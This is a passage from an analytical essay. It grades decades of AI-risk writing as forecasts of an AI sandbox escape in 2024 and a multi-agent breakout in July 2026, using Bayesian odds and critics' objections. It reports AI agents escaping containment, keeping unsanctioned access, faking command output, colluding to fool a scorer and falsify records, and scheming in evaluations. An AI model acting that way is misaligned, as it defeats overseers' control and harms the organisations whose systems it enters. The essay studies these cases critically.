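- 1 means that the text allows for such a thing.
- 2 means that it states when to expect it.
- 3 means that it describes the right kind of thing.
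- 4 means that it also gives the right reason.

"Miss" means the text leads readers to expect something else. "Open" means OpenAI published too little to check the text against, and a dash means the text makes no real forecast about that link.

| Text | Motive | Opening | Knowledge of the boundary | Use of the access | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lampson (1973) | Miss | 2 | – | Miss | – |
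| Vinge (1993) | Miss | Miss | Open | Miss | Open |
| Yudkowsky's rules (2002) | Miss | 1 | Open | – | Open |
| Omohundro (2008) | 3 | 1 | – | Miss | – |
| Chalmers (2010) | – | 1 | Open | – | Open |
| Bostrom (2012, 2014) | 3 | Miss | – | Miss | – |
| Babcock and colleagues (2016, 2017) | 3 | 3 | – | 3 | Open |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) | 2 | – | – | – | Open |
| OpenAI's code sandbox (2021) | Miss | 3 | – | 1 | – |
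| Branwen's story (2022) | 1 | Miss | – | Miss | Open |
| Auto-GPT entry (2023) | Miss | 3 | – | 1 | – |

The table omits Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem and the collections of odd results from games and simulators because they were not meant to predict how an agent would leave a sandbox.

No text in the table earns a 4 for motive, because none names a broken task as the reason for leaving. There is a case for giving Babcock and colleagues a 4, since their Mario player attacks the host because no score inside the console is high enough, much as o1-preview turned to the host because it could not reach its target. But nothing in the Mario example is broken, and the player leaves for a larger reward than the game can offer, whereas o1-preview was only trying to get the flag it had been assigned. The paper therefore gets the kind of motive right but not the reason for it.

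Their score of 3 for the opening is more generous, since it is based on the half-sentence about unintended connections. Most of the paper is about software flaws, so a reader who considered all of it would record a miss.

Lampson scores 2 for the opening because his rule about calling unconfined programs states a condition that the Docker host met. He does not score 3 because his concern was data leaks.

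### How far one run can move the odds

Even a good match is weak evidence if a rival explanation fits almost as well. Suppose that the rival to convergent drives is ordinary troubleshooting, in which a model tries whatever tools are at hand to finish a broken job and then stops. Bayes' rule gives

odds after the run = odds before it × P(run | drives) / P(run | troubleshooting).

The probabilities here are illustrative. If the 2024 behaviour has a probability of 0.8 under the drives explanation and 0.6 under the troubleshooting explanation, the likelihood ratio is 1.33. Someone who began with even odds should then give the drives explanation a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%.

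The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. On these numbers, the drives hypothesis would pass 60% of the time even if it were false. Ten independent runs of the same kind would raise the 57% to about 95%, but repeated runs of one model are far from independent because they share its training.

A different observation would help much more.

| Observation | Probability under drives | Probability under troubleshooting | Drives, starting from even odds |
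|---|---|---|---|
| Uses an open interface when the target is down | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% |
| Keeps its access after the task is done | 0.5 | 0.05 | 91% |
| Drops its access after the task is done | 0.5 | 0.95 | 34% |

An administrator who has fixed a fault has little reason to keep access, but an agent that values access for its own future use does. It is too early to conclude that o1-preview dropped its access after reading the flag. OpenAI reported no lasting access but published only a summary, and the attempt may have ended when the model had the flag. If the model did drop its access, the first and third rows together put the probability of the drives explanation at about 41%, slightly below where it started.

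The July 2026 agents kept access but did not believe they had finished, so their conduct does not test the second row either. A cleaner experiment would leave an agent with a working target, an open interface and plenty of time after it submitted its answer.

### Objections to counting the matches

Critics often complain that the classical warnings are vague enough to fit anything. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work at the AI company Mechanize, make this complaint at length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They were responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs trained by present methods will have alien preferences and eventually kill everyone. Barnett and his coauthors accuse the pair of failing to foresee language models, or how easily developers could make them friendly, and then declaring every new result compatible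 with their views. The result, they write, is "an unfalsifiable theory that only ever explains data after the fact". Their essay does not discuss the 2024 run.

Barnett and his co-authors add that the misbehaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, is rare, and is human rather than alien. They compare suspicion of friendly AIs to suspicion that a coworker's homemade cookies are part of a plot to poison everyone. That is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

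A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected that they accept only empirical evidence, a move Yudkowsky had anticipated years earlier. This objection does not answer their charge, because a theory can rest on good arguments and still predict nothing. A better reply is that if the pessimist and the optimist expect the same behaviour from every system short of superintelligence, present evidence cannot test either view, and the optimist cannot claim it as support.

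It is too strong to call the older texts on drives empty. In July 2026 some agents gave up their own runs and others faked the output of commands, both against Omohundro's expectations. At least on a natural reading, these are failed predictions, and an empty theory would have made no predictions that could fail. But Omohundro's defenders then have to accept these failures, and can't excuse them all by saying the system was not yet advanced enough while still counting every success.

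Barnett and colleagues also list reward hacking among the most plausible future risks, because it has direct precedents. OpenAI presented the 2024 run as reward hacking, so the two sides could agree about the run and still disagree about whether it has anything to do with extinction. Omohundro derived his AI drives from having goals at all, and people have goals too, so it doesn't help the essay's case that restarting a container is a very human thing to do.

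#### Remembered hits and forgotten misses

Mayo discusses a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. With so many pairs to check, some strong correlations were bound to appear by chance. A search through fifty years of writing for passages that resemble one incident has the same weakness.

As a rough check, seven of the table's 28 cells with either a grade or a miss reach grade 3. If a loose guess had a one in five chance of reaching that grade, luck alone would produce between five and six. The choice of texts also makes the literature look more predictive, because people looking for forerunners tend to remember the ones that fit.

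However, the good grades follow a pattern, whereas luck would have scattered them at random. Authors who reasoned about persuasion got nearly all their definite claims wrong. Those who reasoned about goals did well on the motive, and those who thought about software did well on the opening. This suggests that each group understood something about its own part of the problem.

#### What security engineers would have expected anyway

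The July 2026 attack may have been foreseeable without a theory of AI. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practice would have prevented it. She calls talk of the models' autonomy a "convenient framing" that lets OpenAI avoid responsibility.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) also doesn't rely on a theory of machine motives, but for nearly opposite reasons. Its title comes from Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984, after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, that even flawless management cannot prevent every accident in a complex system. The commentary compares the attack with the Morris worm of 1988, which a graduate student wrote to measure the size of the internet. A bug made it spread to about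 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the total at the time.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Musgrave counted a consequence of a theory as novel only if it did not also follow from the best rival theory. The opening in the 2024 sandbox fails this test, because engineers at OpenAI had put firewall rules around a sandbox three years earlier without considering machine goals. The motive does better, because engineers usually have in mind a human attacker or code that a human wrote, such as the Morris worm, and nobody had planned the 2024 attack on the Docker host.

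Some engineers' explanations also include the theory they are supposed to replace. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, Professor Justin Cappos attributes the July escape to models pursuing an assigned goal by any available means unless their training teaches them not to. Omohundro attached almost the same condition to the AI drives he described in 2008. Still, an engineer who thought of o1-preview as a keen junior administrator would also have expected it to try the open interface, so the motive was only moderately novel as a prediction.

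#### Models that have read the warnings

Language models learn from text that includes hacker stories, science fiction and essays about escaping AIs, so they might be acting out what they have read. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a social media user who dismissed the July attack because the model "was trained on Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi". The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, found this irrelevant, arguing that the victim of an attack hardly cares where the attacker got the idea and that people should be more worried if stories come true because models read them.

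If a story about an AI escaping leads an agent to escape, the event is evidence that such stories can be dangerous as training data. It provides very little evidence about whether the author's reasoning was sound.

The 2024 run does not look much like the famous stories, though. o1-preview did not plead with anyone or copy itself, and it began by trying to repair its target. Its behavior probably came more from ordinary technical documentation than from Vinge. The older learning systems are stronger evidence, because the boat that circled in the lagoon and the circuit that picked up radio signals exploited faults without being trained on any text. To settle the point, researchers could train two similar models, one with no writing about AI escape in its training data, and give both a target that isn't running and an open interface.

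#### Six runs in 141,006

Anthropic's first search found that Claude had entered real organisations' systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. This looks like a point for Barnett and colleagues, who stress how rarely AIs misbehave. But the figure combines two things:

P(crossing) = P(reason and opening) × P(crossing | reason and opening).

If, hypothetically, only 60 of those runs had offered both an obstacle and a way out, the models would have taken unsanctioned actions in 10% of the runs that tested them. Rates were certainly higher where agents had more reason and opportunity to take such actions, as in the UK institute's test, where 10 of 122 runs contained them.

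Whether the rarity of escapes counts against a forecast depends on the forecast's wording. Rare escapes are consistent with a forecast that escape is possible. Omohundro made a stronger claim, that a chess robot "will" try to break into other machines. Rarity could count against that claim, but only if researchers found that most agents with a reason and an opportunity to escape stayed in their sandboxes.

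### Claims of confirmation from 2024 to 2026

People began to claim that the predictions had been confirmed as soon as OpenAI described the 2024 run. In *GPT-o1*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the results showed "the Yudkowsky-style alignment problems are here, and inevitable". The post lists instrumental convergence, deceptive alignment and a willingness to break out of a virtual machine among these problems, though the last goes beyond what OpenAI had reported.

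Most of the replies concerned Apollo's tests. The commenter nostalgebraist pointed out that the model had deceived only fictional developers in a role play, to pursue a goal the testers had given it, and argued that an experiment simulating a world in which Yudkowsky's prophecies have come true cannot show that they have. The blogger answered that the model schemes whenever scheming serves the goal it is pursuing, whoever supplied that goal. Another commenter asked how any single report could show that a problem was inevitable, since that would require a comparison with some ingredient removed.

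Nobody had staged the hacking run, so the only objection that applies to it is that one run of one model cannot show that all models would inevitably do the same. In December 2024 thezvi made the more modest claim that o1's scheming in Apollo's tests should have been "the great surprise of absolutely no one".

The July 2026 attack revived the argument on a larger scale. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists mitigating factors: the test was about hacking, OpenAI had switched off some guardrails, and it may have botched the environment. The post then rejects the defence that the AI was only trying to do what it had been told, because "that's how misalignment was always going to work". The hypothetical machine that turns the world into paperclips was also following its instructions.

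The post cites *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast that companies would train language models on long tasks. *AI 2027* argued that this training would give the models goals based on success at those tasks. It more plausibly counts as a prediction of the July attack than anything from 2008, because it ties the behaviour to a stated change in training. It was published too late to predict the 2024 run.

Pueyo argues more broadly in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* that because "this is exactly what doomers predicted", their other predictions have become more likely, including that AIs will copy themselves across the internet and try to neutralise humans. In his work on prediction, Marc Lange warns against arbitrary conjunctions, which are bundles of claims where support for one gives no support to the rest. For example, correctly predicting rain and an election result doesn't make someone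 more credible about the price of copper. Correct predictions of escape therefore support predictions of takeover only if one mechanism produces both, and there is much less evidence for such a mechanism than for escape.

The Institute for Security and Technology also claimed foreknowledge in the title of its analysis, which was based on an indications-and-warnings method for loss of control. A list of warning signs supports such a claim better than memory does, if the analysts finalized the list before the incidents.

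Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* calls the attack "the world's most predictable thing" and expresses surprise that it had shaken Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It also responds to what it presents as the economist Tyler Cowen's argument that a fairly harmless first case should reduce people's fears. The post compares this with judging a hurricane by the light rain from its first cloud. The comparison works if the danger is known to grow, as it is with a hurricane, but whether the danger from AI will grow is part of what the two sides dispute.

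The same post includes warnings against overclaiming. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued that the attack did not prove that current alignment techniques fail, because OpenAI might not have applied them to some of the models involved. He feared that people who worry about misalignment would claim too much and then "look foolish when more evidence comes out". David Spies blamed the design of the benchmark, which could fail an agent for finding a genuine way in that the designers had not intended.

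Other sceptics distrusted the source of the story. An article in Lawfare observed that OpenAI had portrayed its models as too capable to contain, rather than itself as negligent, and concluded that "the apology doubles as an advertisement". Platformer considered a similar argument but doubted that any publicity benefit outweighs the risk of an uncontrollable model that might attack other companies. Both points are reasonable, but the suspicion applies less to the 2024 run, which OpenAI described in a few sentences of a long safety report.

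Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack, had taken such risks seriously for years, but the attack still surprised her, which weighs against calling it predictable. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) lists five things she had wrong when the investigation began. She had expected a few separate breakouts but found 1,200 agents communicating with one another. She had assumed they were trying to get the answers, but most were trying to learn how to fool the scorer. She was also surprised that they made sacrifices for one another and tried to falsify records.

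Cotra also made her own forecast in August 2026, writing that within six months leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden and lasting operation inside an AI company. Unlike most of the older warnings, it has a date, so people can start checking it in February 2027.
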